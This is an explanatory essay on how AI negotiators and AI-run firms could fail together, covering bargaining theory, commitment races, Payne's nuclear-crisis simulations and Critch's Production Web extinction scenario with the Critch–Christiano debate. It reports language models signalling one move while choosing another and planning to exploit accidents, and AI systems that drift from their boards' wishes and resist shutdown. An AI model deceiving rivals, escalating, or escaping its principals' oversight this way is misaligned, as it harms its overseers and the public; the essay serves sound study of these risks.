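Both states would prefer an agreement in which A takes 30 a year forever. A would get 300, compared with the 200 it expects from war, and B would get 700. But next year A would gain by demanding more, and nobody could hold it to its promise. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not a later attack. A could avoid the war by giving up some of its future strength, if there were a reliable way to do so.

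This is one reason to worry about rapid and uneven progress in AI. A state or company that expects a rival's systems to overtake its own has the same motive as B, even if it fully understands the rival's intentions.

A large advantage for whoever attacks first can also rule out a stable deal. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, the attacker wins it with probability 0.75, and fighting costs each side 20. Each side then expects 55 from attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both sides 55. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself, since states usually live for years with the same weapons before a crisis. He thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to overcome.

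Fearon (1995) finds indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three explanations for war. Only one person can occupy a throne, but states can compensate each other with money, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem rather than a separate cause, because drawing lots for a throne would work if each side could trust the other to accept losing.

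### Bargainers from different developers

Economists and scholars of international relations developed these explanations long before AI researchers took them up, and Fearon did not claim that hidden information and commitment problems were new. AI researchers asked what else could go wrong when separate developers build the negotiators.

Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in assuming that rational people with the same information agree on the odds, but AI systems trained separately might not. If each side's system is certain that its own side would win a war over the 100, each will demand at least 80, and no deal is possible.

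Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats each principal's choice of an AI system as a move in a game. Ideally, the systems would produce a result that all the principals consider fair, and no principal could gain by deploying a different system. Clifton, the Center on Long-Term Risk researcher behind the agenda on conflict, identified two obstacles that remain even if the principals agree on what is fair:

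- The *equilibrium selection problem* is that several pairs of systems may meet these conditions, and a system from one pair may do very badly with a system from another. The cars that learned to drive on different sides of the road had this problem.
- The *prior selection problem* is that the systems may begin with different beliefs about things they cannot observe, such as how strong the other side is.

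One reader replied that principals who agree on what is fair could deploy a single joint system. People do something similar when they form a team with a common goal. But rival states would have to trust each other to build and run that system, and a lack of trust often keeps them from settling.

More experience does not always correct a mistaken belief. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton discusses cases where the available evidence fits more than one explanation of another agent's behavior. For example, a state that has never carried out a threat may be bluffing, or it may never have been pushed far enough. The difference appears only in a crisis, when a wrong guess could be catastrophic.

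### Which deal is fair?

Agents may also disagree about fairness even when they know each other's payoffs exactly. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two agents that gain only if they choose the same option. The table gives agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 chooses X | Agent 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses X** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
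| **Agent 1 chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Three reasonable rules lead to different solutions. Maximising the total payoff means choosing X, which produces 5 rather than 4. Helping the worse-off agent as much as possible means choosing Y. Maximising the product of the two payoffs, a rule the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, means tossing a coin to choose between X and Y. The coin toss gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, while X and Y each have a product of 4.

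If developers build different rules into their agents, the agents can fail to cooperate even though each is trying to be fair. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. It does not arise in symmetric games. If matching on one option gave the agents 3 and 2, and matching on the other gave them 2 and 3, every impartial rule would accept a fair coin toss between the two.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four simple games and compared how well they did with their training partners and with agents trained separately. In the prisoner's dilemma and a related coin-collecting game, which have one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated too. In two games with lopsided payoffs like those in the table, separately trained agents did slightly worse together than training partners did if both used the same fairness rule, and much worse if they used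 different ones. In one game, an agent sometimes mistook another fairness rule for cheating and punished the agent following it.

Stastny and colleagues found that agents did better when they had a list of acceptable rules and switched rules when their partner seemed to be following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no rule in common.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. When an agent that accepts either of two rules meets an agent that accepts only one of them, the first ends up following the second's preferred rule. Each principal therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents get nothing, so choosing which agent to deploy is a game of Chicken. The experiments also made the problem easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers wrote the lists of rules and the agents knew each other's payoffs.

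### Commitment races

Refusing to concede works best for the agent that commits to it first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this can push agents to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully about the consequences.

In the war example, suppose B's system binds itself to reject any offer below 60. A expects only 34 from fighting, so its best response is to offer 60 and keep 40. But A's system could instead bind itself first, committing never to offer more than 10. If each system commits before learning of the other's commitment, they fight whether B is weak or strong, and they lose 40 every time, compared with an average of 16 without the commitments.

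The argument applies to agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences. Kokotajlo says such agents do not care about the past, including whether someone created their current situation maliciously. They give in to a commitment even if the other side made it to exploit them, so an agent can gain by committing first. An agent with a firm policy of resisting such commitments would give others less reason to make them, but that policy is also a commitment, and two such policies could clash.

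Thomas Schelling and other strategists had already studied the advantage of limiting one's own options. Kokotajlo worries that an AI system might be able to modify itself, and so make lasting commitments very early. He introduced his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, but a year later he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

It is unclear whether highly capable systems would avoid commitment races. They might recognise the problem, but skill at other problems does not guarantee skill at this one, and people could also build bad commitments into early systems. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally claimed that a superintelligent system could avoid the problem. In April 2025, its author added that the argument might have a fatal flaw, but still thought the proposed solution might stop slightly incompatible commitments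 from leading to disaster.

Another proposal is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. However, everyone would have to accept the delay, and it could start new races over who decides last. The argument that commitment races are a risk is still mainly theoretical. It is strongest if commitments are quick to make and hard to undo, and if each side can see the other's commitment only after making its own.

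### Agents that can read each other's code

AI negotiators could let each other inspect their code, as the two fishing programs did to reach a *program equilibrium* in which both held back. In principle, this could help with several of the causes of breakdown.

If A's system could reliably see whether B was strong, hidden information would no longer lead to war, because A would offer 10 to a weak B and 50 to a strong one. But under these bargaining rules B would gain nothing from being inspected, because it would always get only what it expected from fighting. A weak B would even lose 40 if A had initially thought it was probably strong, because inspection would reduce A's offer from 50 to 10. B would therefore need a share of what avoiding war saves in return for allowing inspection.

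When promises can't be enforced, a program could still show that it will keep an agreement for as long as the other side does. The other side would have to know that this program is the one running and that its owner won't replace it later. It would also have to predict the program's behaviour from its code, which is difficult with the large neural networks behind current AI systems. Much of what matters in a war, such as the number of missiles a state has, isn't in the negotiator's code.

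Open code also does not settle which deal to choose. In the game with options X and Y, one program could accept only X and another only Y. Each could be part of a program equilibrium with a suitable partner, but together they would earn nothing.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the *safe Pareto improvement*, a way to reduce the damage without first agreeing on a deal. The principals change the game their agents play so that every principal does at least as well as in the original game, and sometimes better, however the agents would have played it.

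*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains why most changes to a game are not safe in this sense. Suppose you can choose whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, and there may be no way to know that.

In the war example, A and B could agree to replace any war with a lottery that has the same odds of winning and destroys nothing. Their systems would bargain as before, with A offering 10 and a strong B refusing. The lottery would then give A an expected 30 instead of the 10 expected from war, and B an expected 70 instead of 50. A weak B would still accept 10. Neither state would be worse off, whether B is strong or weak, and the average loss of 16 would disappear.

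This works only if the systems bargain as if refusal still led to a costly war. Otherwise, a weak B would refuse the offer of 10, because the lottery would be worth 30 to it. The principals could prevent this by giving their systems goals under which losing the lottery, or even taking part in it, is as bad as the corresponding outcome of a war.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally states the necessary assumption that agents will play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure and neither contains an option that is always worse than another. This is plausible for a program that responds only to payoffs, but less so for a language model that also reacts to how someone describes the situation.

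The principals also have an incentive to cheat. If a weak B's owner secretly told its system that the lottery was harmless, the system would hold out and B would gain. Each side therefore needs a way to check the other's instructions.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to agents that can read each other's code. Each program first works out what would happen if both sides used their default strategies. If the result would be wasteful, the programs *renegotiate*, replacing it with an outcome that is better for both. They still need compatible ways of choosing the replacement. In the game with X and Y, both options are better than getting nothing, so the programs could disagree again over which one to choose.

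### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The theory assumes ideal bargainers, but experiments show how actual AI systems behave when their interests conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

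On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

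The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was returning to their starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The models' success depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. The win rates in the table leave out games between copies of the same model.

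| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% |

Several results resemble the bargaining problems in the theory. Public signals matched private actions only about 70% of the time, so a peaceful signal was weak evidence of peaceful intentions. After an accident, a model could not prove that the escalation was unintended, and some models decided to exploit the misunderstanding. Gemini, for example, planned to use an accident to appear more willing to take risks than it was.

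GPT-5.2's behaviour also shows how a long record can mislead. In one game, it was restrained for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened. The earlier turns fitted both a model that would never use nuclear weapons and one that would use them only when about to lose, which is the kind of uncertainty Clifton describes.

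The absence of concessions is weaker evidence of bargaining breakdown than it seems. Every game had a winner, so if a model cared only about winning, it had nothing to gain from a compromise and there was no bargaining range. The models also had no way to make enforceable agreements. Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts helped selfish models cooperate, though in much simpler games.

Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The instructions encouraged boldness in places, telling one side that its opportunity might not come again and describing one leader as unpredictable. The deadlines also came with different storylines, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The win rates are rough because they come from only 21 games, and developers have since released newer models.

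Earlier studies that Payne cites point in a similar direction. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes both escalation and arms control, which is closer to a situation where both sides can gain from a deal.

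### Is a failed bargain an alignment failure?

The war between A and B is an interaction failure if we judge each system by what it could have known, as with the cars that used different sides of the road. Each system did as well for its state as it could with the information it had, and war still followed 40% of the time. In hindsight, though, A's system should have offered 50 to a strong B. The war over the territory is a clearer case, because nobody had hidden information and B's system would have served B worse by waiting.

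A bargaining failure between two stubborn agents with different ideas of fairness is harder to classify. If agent 2 always chooses Y, agent 1 gets a payoff of 2 by giving in and 0 by holding out, so holding out serves its principal badly. But the principal may have had a good reason to make it stubborn, since a stubborn agent does well against a flexible one. The failure then results from the two principals' combined choices, and more obedient agents would not prevent it.

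Payne's results suggest that principals could face such a choice with language models. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time to the other two models, which took advantage of its restraint. Claude won all of its games against the other models, so a state that chose a model by this record would prefer Claude. But when two copies of Claude played each other, they crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon, although one slowly lost territory.

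## Can competition between AI-run firms or states cause a disaster that no single system causes?

Competition can lead people to give AI systems more freedom than they would like, because they expect their rivals to do the same. In March 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which this pressure ends in human extinction without any single person, company or machine being the main cause.

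### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Critch uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, for a group process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

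Critch suspects that aligning or shutting down one system or company may not stop some dangerous processes involving AI, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the systems and companies operate. Similarly, if you want to keep one friend out of a restaurant, persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading that friend to leave the group.

A *control loop* keeps such a process going by correcting departures from its course, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. In a market, a firm that produces more slowly than its rivals loses business, so it either speeds up or shrinks. Either way, fast producers end up with more of the economy. Critch does not treat the process itself as an agent. He thinks some RAAPs are good, and would welcome one in which organisations compete to find better ways of regulating AI.

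Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that "agent-agnostic" describes cases where roles explain an outcome better than particular agents do. Someone studying a market this way would ask whether it has a monopoly, or whether companies are likely to capture their regulator, before asking what any one firm did.

The general worry predates Critch's work. In 2015, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argued that in fast, high-stakes contests such as warfare, people whose opponents use autonomous systems may have little choice but to use them too. In 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about an "ascended economy" of companies that operate without humans. Critch added to this by stressing that the steps are interchangeable, so if one participant is stopped, another takes over the work.

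### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a company's finances and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and even replaces some chief executives.

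Highly automated companies negotiate faster and begin to trade heavily with one another. Mining, construction and robotic manufacturing companies soon form a "production web" that can supply everything its members need without any outside company. One company in the web develops an assistant that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies.

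For a time, people do very well, because goods are extremely cheap and displaced workers have received generous payments. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without useful records. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices.

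By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended facilities. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells the story four times with different details.

| Version | What is different |
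|---|---|
| 1a | Software takes over management first and engineering later. Companies abandon banks. |
| 1b | Software takes over engineering first and management later. |
| 1c | Some banks automate and keep up. Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. |
| 1d | Organisations run by software start the process, and they are covering the Earth with factories early in the second year. |

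The last version begins with a company that releases free bargaining software to promote its new digital currency. Developers use the software to create organisations that find and broker deals by email. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they do business with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. One organisation builds free houses, which makes people reluctant to oppose it. In the second year, three of the organisations build factories that make more factories, and agree to divide the Earth among themselves to avoid a war.

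In every version, competitive pressure to produce increases automation and reduces human control. If the reader already accepts that this pressure is strong enough, the matching endings show that the story depends little on which job software takes over first. They are not evidence that the process is robust, because Critch wrote all four.

Version 1c makes the most debatable claim, that governments will compete to weaken their rules. Some do, but Critch's post also cites a 2020 study by Will Hunt that found precedents for races towards higher or middling standards. Hunt expected the direction to vary by industry.

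### Flash War

In a shorter story, about deterrence rather than trade, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, hoping to discourage an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically with full force, and one of them malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people make the final decision, but they have public instructions to retaliate if they perceive an attack, and a false alarm leads to the same result.

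Critch accepts that one could call this an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But a false alarm is so dangerous only because each country deters the other by threatening to annihilate it. Less distrust, or a way to de-escalate, would also reduce the risk.

The second version assumes that the people obey their instructions. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false and reported a malfunction. Replacing a person who might hesitate with software that never does could change the outcome, so deterrence is less agent-agnostic than Critch's two versions suggest.

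### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems together have already caused trouble faster than people could respond. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss in a little over half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day.

The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that September. They focused on E-mini contracts, which let investors bet on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., when markets were already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

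High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon tried to resell them. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This rapid reselling raised the trading volume, and the investor's program responded by selling faster.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. The disorder had also spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

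Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and two colleagues examined transaction records from that day and the three days before for a 2017 article in the *Journal of Finance*. They found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell, so behaviour that was ordinary on other days was part of the crash. Other causes may have contributed. In 2015, American authorities charged the British trader Navinder Sarao with manipulating the market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud.

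The crash was only partly an interaction failure. The high-frequency traders' software mostly worked as intended, and testing one firm's program alone would not have revealed the danger. But a program that sells billions of dollars' worth of contracts at any price harms its owner's interests, and that is an ordinary failure to give it the right instructions.

The 2010 flash crash also differs from the Production Web because someone could still stop it. The feedback between trading volume and selling lasted minutes, and a five-second trading pause helped to break it. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. This supports Critch's view that a rule for all participants can work where fixing one participant would not, although here a single exchange could impose the rule.

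### At which decision does a firm stop serving its owners?

Paul Christiano doubted that the Production Web had much to do with the number of AI systems. In the comments, he asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would aim to maximise production. Such a company would also automate, trade quickly and invest heavily, but it would do so to benefit its owners eventually. He asked at which decision it would stop serving them. If food and oxygen ran short, a company that served people should work as hard to secure those supplies as it had to build factories.

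The story gives him some support. It describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters, shaped by early training in productive business practices, which sounds like an ordinary alignment failure.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that a nearly perfect system can still behave quite differently from a perfect one. For example, 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the same power is almost zero. This calculation applies to a million independent errors that each do lasting damage, but it overstates the danger if people find and correct the errors.

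In Critch's scenario, a company's directors at first meet regularly with its automated chief executive and adjust its course. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating like this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

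Christiano called this chief executive plainly misaligned. He argued that alignment research tries to prevent systems that keep their principal happy with each decision while drifting away from what the principal really wants, and systems that take their principal's property and won't return it on request. He considered both central examples of the problem. Critch was willing to call such firms "misaligned", but he maintained that each board had knowingly accepted the loss of alignment because its rivals were doing the same.

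Another commenter suggested that the two disagreed about how hard the check-ins would be. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, a system that relied on them would be only slightly misaligned. If each one took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the system would never have been close to aligned.

### When would boards drop the checks?

A simple game helps separate the two positions. Suppose two equal companies each decide whether to keep their check-ins. A company that drops them while its rival keeps them takes business worth g from the rival. Dropping them also costs a company x, because it makes decisions its board would have prevented. The table lists company A's result first.

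| | B keeps checks | B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps checks** | 0, 0 | −g, g − x |
| **A drops checks** | g − x, −g | −x, −x |

If g is greater than x, each company does better by dropping the checks, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off by x. If x is greater than g, both keep them. No board would knowingly accept human extinction to gain an advantage over a competitor. For this game to end in disaster, the boards would have to misjudge x, drop many small checks whose effects add up, or ignore harm to people outside the company.

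If a system remained faithful without supervision, x would be almost zero, and it would hardly matter that the boards had stopped checking. Christiano expects an aligned system to behave this way. Quicker check-ins would instead reduce g, which would make boards less tempted to drop them. Critch accepted that making systems easier to align would make the trade-off less tempting. But he thought companies already had strong reasons to work on alignment, so an additional researcher could do more good by studying how companies might agree to keep the checks.

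In a formal model first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. A team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. The danger can increase with more teams, greater hostility between them and, more surprisingly, better information about one another's progress.

In recent simulations by Willis and colleagues, most users in large groups switched to selfish assistants. The simulations show how competition can spread a harmful product even when no one wants the result. They didn't include human supervision, so they don't show how readily companies would give it up.

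### Many slightly misaligned systems

One commenter described a case that combines the two explanations. In it, two AI systems each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Each is nearly aligned, yet their competition makes the Earth uninhabitable.

Suppose there are 100 AI systems, and each can seize resources worth 10 from the others by doing damage that harms humanity by 1. If each gives a weight of 0.1 to its own resources and 0.9 to the damage, it weighs a gain of 0.1 × 10 = 1 against a loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so all of them do it. They gain nothing on average, because they are taking resources from each other, and humanity loses 100. If there were only two systems and each had to do half of that damage to seize resources worth 10, each would weigh a gain of 1 against a loss of 0.9 × 50 = 45, and neither would do it.

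Competition between many systems can therefore turn a slight misalignment into a catastrophe. But if every system is supposed to serve humanity, the misalignment is still necessary, because a system that gave no weight to resources would never seize them. If each system instead worked for a different principal, and the 10% reflected what that principal wanted, the catastrophe would be an interaction failure.

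Critch thought competition was a greater danger than a takeover by a single power. He estimated at least a 10% chance of involuntary human extinction this century after two or more cultures raced to relax control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a single-power takeover. He said both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years, as computer scientists began to discuss such outcomes more openly and governments pressed for regulation.

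### Can people afford to fall behind?

Christiano also argued that supporting humans would cost too little for competition to eliminate them. People who spend some of their income on themselves invest less than those who reinvest almost everything, so their share of the economy shrinks, but only slowly. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income when the average was 99% would lose about half their share by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

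This estimate may be too pessimistic. If growth is proportional to saving, then while the economy grows by a factor of G, the wealth of someone who saves s when the average is S grows by G^(s/S). Their share is therefore multiplied by

G^(s/S − 1) = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

They lose nearly a third of their share rather than half, which strengthens Christiano's argument. They are also about 6,900 times richer than when they started.

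However, Critch's boards aren't choosing how much to save. Check-ins slow down decisions, which could reduce the return on everything a company invests. The same formula applies if we replace s/S with the company's growth rate divided by the average growth rate.

| Growth rate compared with the average | Growth in wealth | Share of the economy compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (saving 95% instead of 99%) | About 6,900-fold | 69% |
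| 90% | About 4,000-fold | 40% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |

If human checks make a company grow 10% more slowly, it keeps 40% of its original share. If they halve its growth rate, it keeps only 1%. Christiano's example shows that people can afford to spend some of their income, but not that they can supervise their machines closely without losing too much of their share.

A smaller share isn't necessarily a disaster, since even the slowest company in the table is 100 times richer. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* makes a similar argument about individuals. If the economy grew 100-fold, someone with only $25,000 in the stock market today would have $2.5 million. This only works if people own something and companies keep paying their shareholders, which stops happening in the Production Web. Wealth also wouldn't protect people if other companies were destroying the atmosphere.

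Christiano recognised that a small share could be dangerous if property rights were insecure, or if blocs that saved more went to war with blocs that saved less. He thought anyone worried about this should discuss treaties that would prevent such wars. He also pointed out that taxes already transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the difference in his example.

### Why would the ruthless firms win?

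Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the early years of rapid automation. Suppose two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values, but a group within A favours efficiency above everything else. The group changes business practices so gradually that neither culture's leaders step in. A's economy pulls ahead and starts to threaten B, so B lets a similar group develop. Eventually the two groups have more power than the cultures that tolerated them.

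Christiano asked what gave the ruthless group its advantage, since people who care about human welfare can also invest and seek influence, then spend the proceeds on other things later. Critch answered that their easiest way to gain influence would often be to copy or invest in the ruthless group's methods. He also expected ruthless groups to cooperate with each other more easily than the two cultures could, because ruthless groups share a simple aim.

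One of the weaker parts of Critch's case is the idea that firms that care only about production could cooperate in ways other firms couldn't. Christiano objected that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition should eliminate firms that cooperate in this way. Critch replied that two firms could still make deals that benefited both. But any two firms with compatible interests could do that, and he gave no concrete example of cooperation available only to firms that care about production alone.

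Christiano published his own scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a week after Critch's and noted that the two were similar in many ways. Rohin Shah covered both in his newsletter and thought each required failures of both alignment and coordination. If either failure was missing, he no longer found the stories very plausible. Several other commenters thought reliable one-to-one alignment would largely prevent such disasters, partly because aligned AI advisers would warn governments in time.

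In 2022, DeepMind's AGI safety team recorded the commenters' objection in *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The survey also counts it as a strength of Critch's account that similar problems already exist without advanced AI, as with fossil fuel companies. That comparison fits an interaction failure better than the Production Web does, because a fossil fuel company can serve its shareholders well while harming everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues developed the related idea that people could slowly lose influence as economies and governments come to need them less.

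### Do markets force firms to be this efficient?

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi called Critch's post one of the most important ever written on AI disaster scenarios, in a review reprinted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, but he found some of its assumptions unconvincing. Asked which ones, he said nearly all the stories assume that a large part of the economy can and does make the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. Shimi thought more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

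The strength of this objection depends on how much faster automated companies would grow. Suppose they start with 1% of the economy and the rest grows by 3% a year. Automated companies would need about 160 years to reach half of the economy if they grew by 6% a year, and about 30 years if they grew by 20%. To get there in the "few years" of Critch's story, they would need an enormous growth advantage, or most existing companies would have to convert at once. Inefficient markets could therefore give people decades to notice the problem and respond, even if they did not prevent the outcome.

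Competition policy could reduce or increase the risk. Gilbert thought the most likely route to multipolar failure was a form of market failure that might call for new antitrust action against AI firms. But breaking up a dominant company creates more competitors, which can increase the danger in a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues modelled. Critch also cites antitrust law as one reason the boards might fail to agree. A competition authority might see an agreement between rivals to keep slow human checks as a cartel, even if it could protect everyone.

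## Would solving single-agent alignment solve the rest?

If developers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what their principals want, each principal could ask its own system how to get along with the other principals' systems. Several researchers argued along these lines in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch published on 31 March 2021. If they are right, interaction failures are mostly another reason to work on single-agent alignment.

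The dispute mixes three questions: whether interaction failures are possible, how much of the total risk from AI they account for, and where one more researcher would do the most good. Someone may be sure that such failures can happen, think they are a small part of the risk, and still want more people to study them because so few do.

Critch's main opponents accepted that aligned systems could still interact badly. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that systems serving different users might interact in a Pareto-inefficient way, and that designers might be able to prevent it. She added that aligned systems may have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so making them safe can't reduce their capability much. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. But Critch's opponents doubted that his stories were examples of this problem, and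 that people needed to solve it themselves.

### Can an uncooperative system design a cooperative one?

Kosoy began by restating Critch's argument as she understood it. Aligning a system makes it somewhat less capable. In a competitive market, a system that can't make deals either gives up some of its alignment or goes out of business. Cooperative systems could all agree to stay aligned and accept the lost capability. Since such deals benefit everyone who makes them, companies would want cooperative systems as soon as somebody knew how to build them, so the obstacle is a lack of technical knowledge.

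She thought the argument had merit but saw a weakness in its last step. An aligned system that is bad at cooperating can still do research, so its principal could ask it to design a cooperative successor. The aligned system would also have a reason to make itself cooperative, even if it thought there was only a small chance that other systems would do the same.

The fishing example shows why even a small chance that the rival's system has changed can make changing worthwhile. Suppose one company's system can turn itself into a program that holds back when it meets another program of the same kind and fishes hard otherwise. If the chance that the rival's system has made the same change is p, the company earns 3 with probability p and 1 the rest of the time, or 1 + 2p on average. Without the change it earns 1, so if changing costs nothing, any p above zero makes it worthwhile.

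The result depends on recognising the other program correctly. Let e be the chance that the rival's system only looks cooperative and then fishes hard. The company earns 0 in that case, so its average becomes

3p + 0 × e + 1 × (1 − p − e) = 1 + 2p − e

If p is 0.05 and e is 0.2, this is 0.9, and the company would have done better not to change its system. A successful fake earns 5 from each honest cooperator it meets, so there is a motive to build one. Kosoy's argument is therefore strongest where systems can verify each other's code or enforce a contract, and weakest with large neural networks whose behaviour nobody can read from their parameters.

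In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts helped selfish models cooperate, which gives her some support. But the researchers guaranteed that the contracts would hold, and rival companies or states often have no such guarantee.

Systems that are willing to cooperate can still disagree about which deal to make. Each company's system would design a successor with its own company in mind, and the successors could end up like the two stubborn agents with different ideas of fairness. Cooperation can also harm third parties. Two shops with aligned systems would have the same incentive to make those systems cooperative, and their customers would pay higher prices as a result.

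Kosoy found it plausible that cooperation reduces to single-agent alignment, but said that researchers definitely needed to understand these questions better. In reply to her first comment, Critch said he wanted more people to work in existing fields, such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, computational social choice, fairness and transparency, and was not asking for a new kind of alignment research.

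Another commenter raised much the same question about the Production Web. One automated chief executive, or more likely several working independently, could warn its board where the acceleration was leading and propose a way for companies to slow down together. It could then approach the other companies, many of which would be looking for a similar scheme. Critch mostly assumes that they fail to agree, and doesn't explain why systems capable of running an economy would be so bad at reaching agreement.

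A third commenter gave a reason to expect AI systems to bargain well. Suppose training doesn't build in a strategy for dealing with rivals, and the system instead works out what a well-informed person would approve of and does that. It would then avoid a ruinous equilibrium because people would not approve of the result, and its bargaining skill should grow along with its other abilities. Systems that bargain badly should also acquire fewer resources, which would limit the damage they can do.

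### What if commitments come before good advice?

Leaving cooperation to AI systems works only if good advice comes before the decisions it is meant to inform. Clifton made this point in a later comment, replying to someone who expected people to be able to hand the problem of coordination between AI systems over to AI. That person saw no reason why systems at least as powerful as humans would make obvious mistakes with one another. They added that politics between countries is also hard, but countries fight far fewer wars than a few hundred years ago, and the trend might continue.

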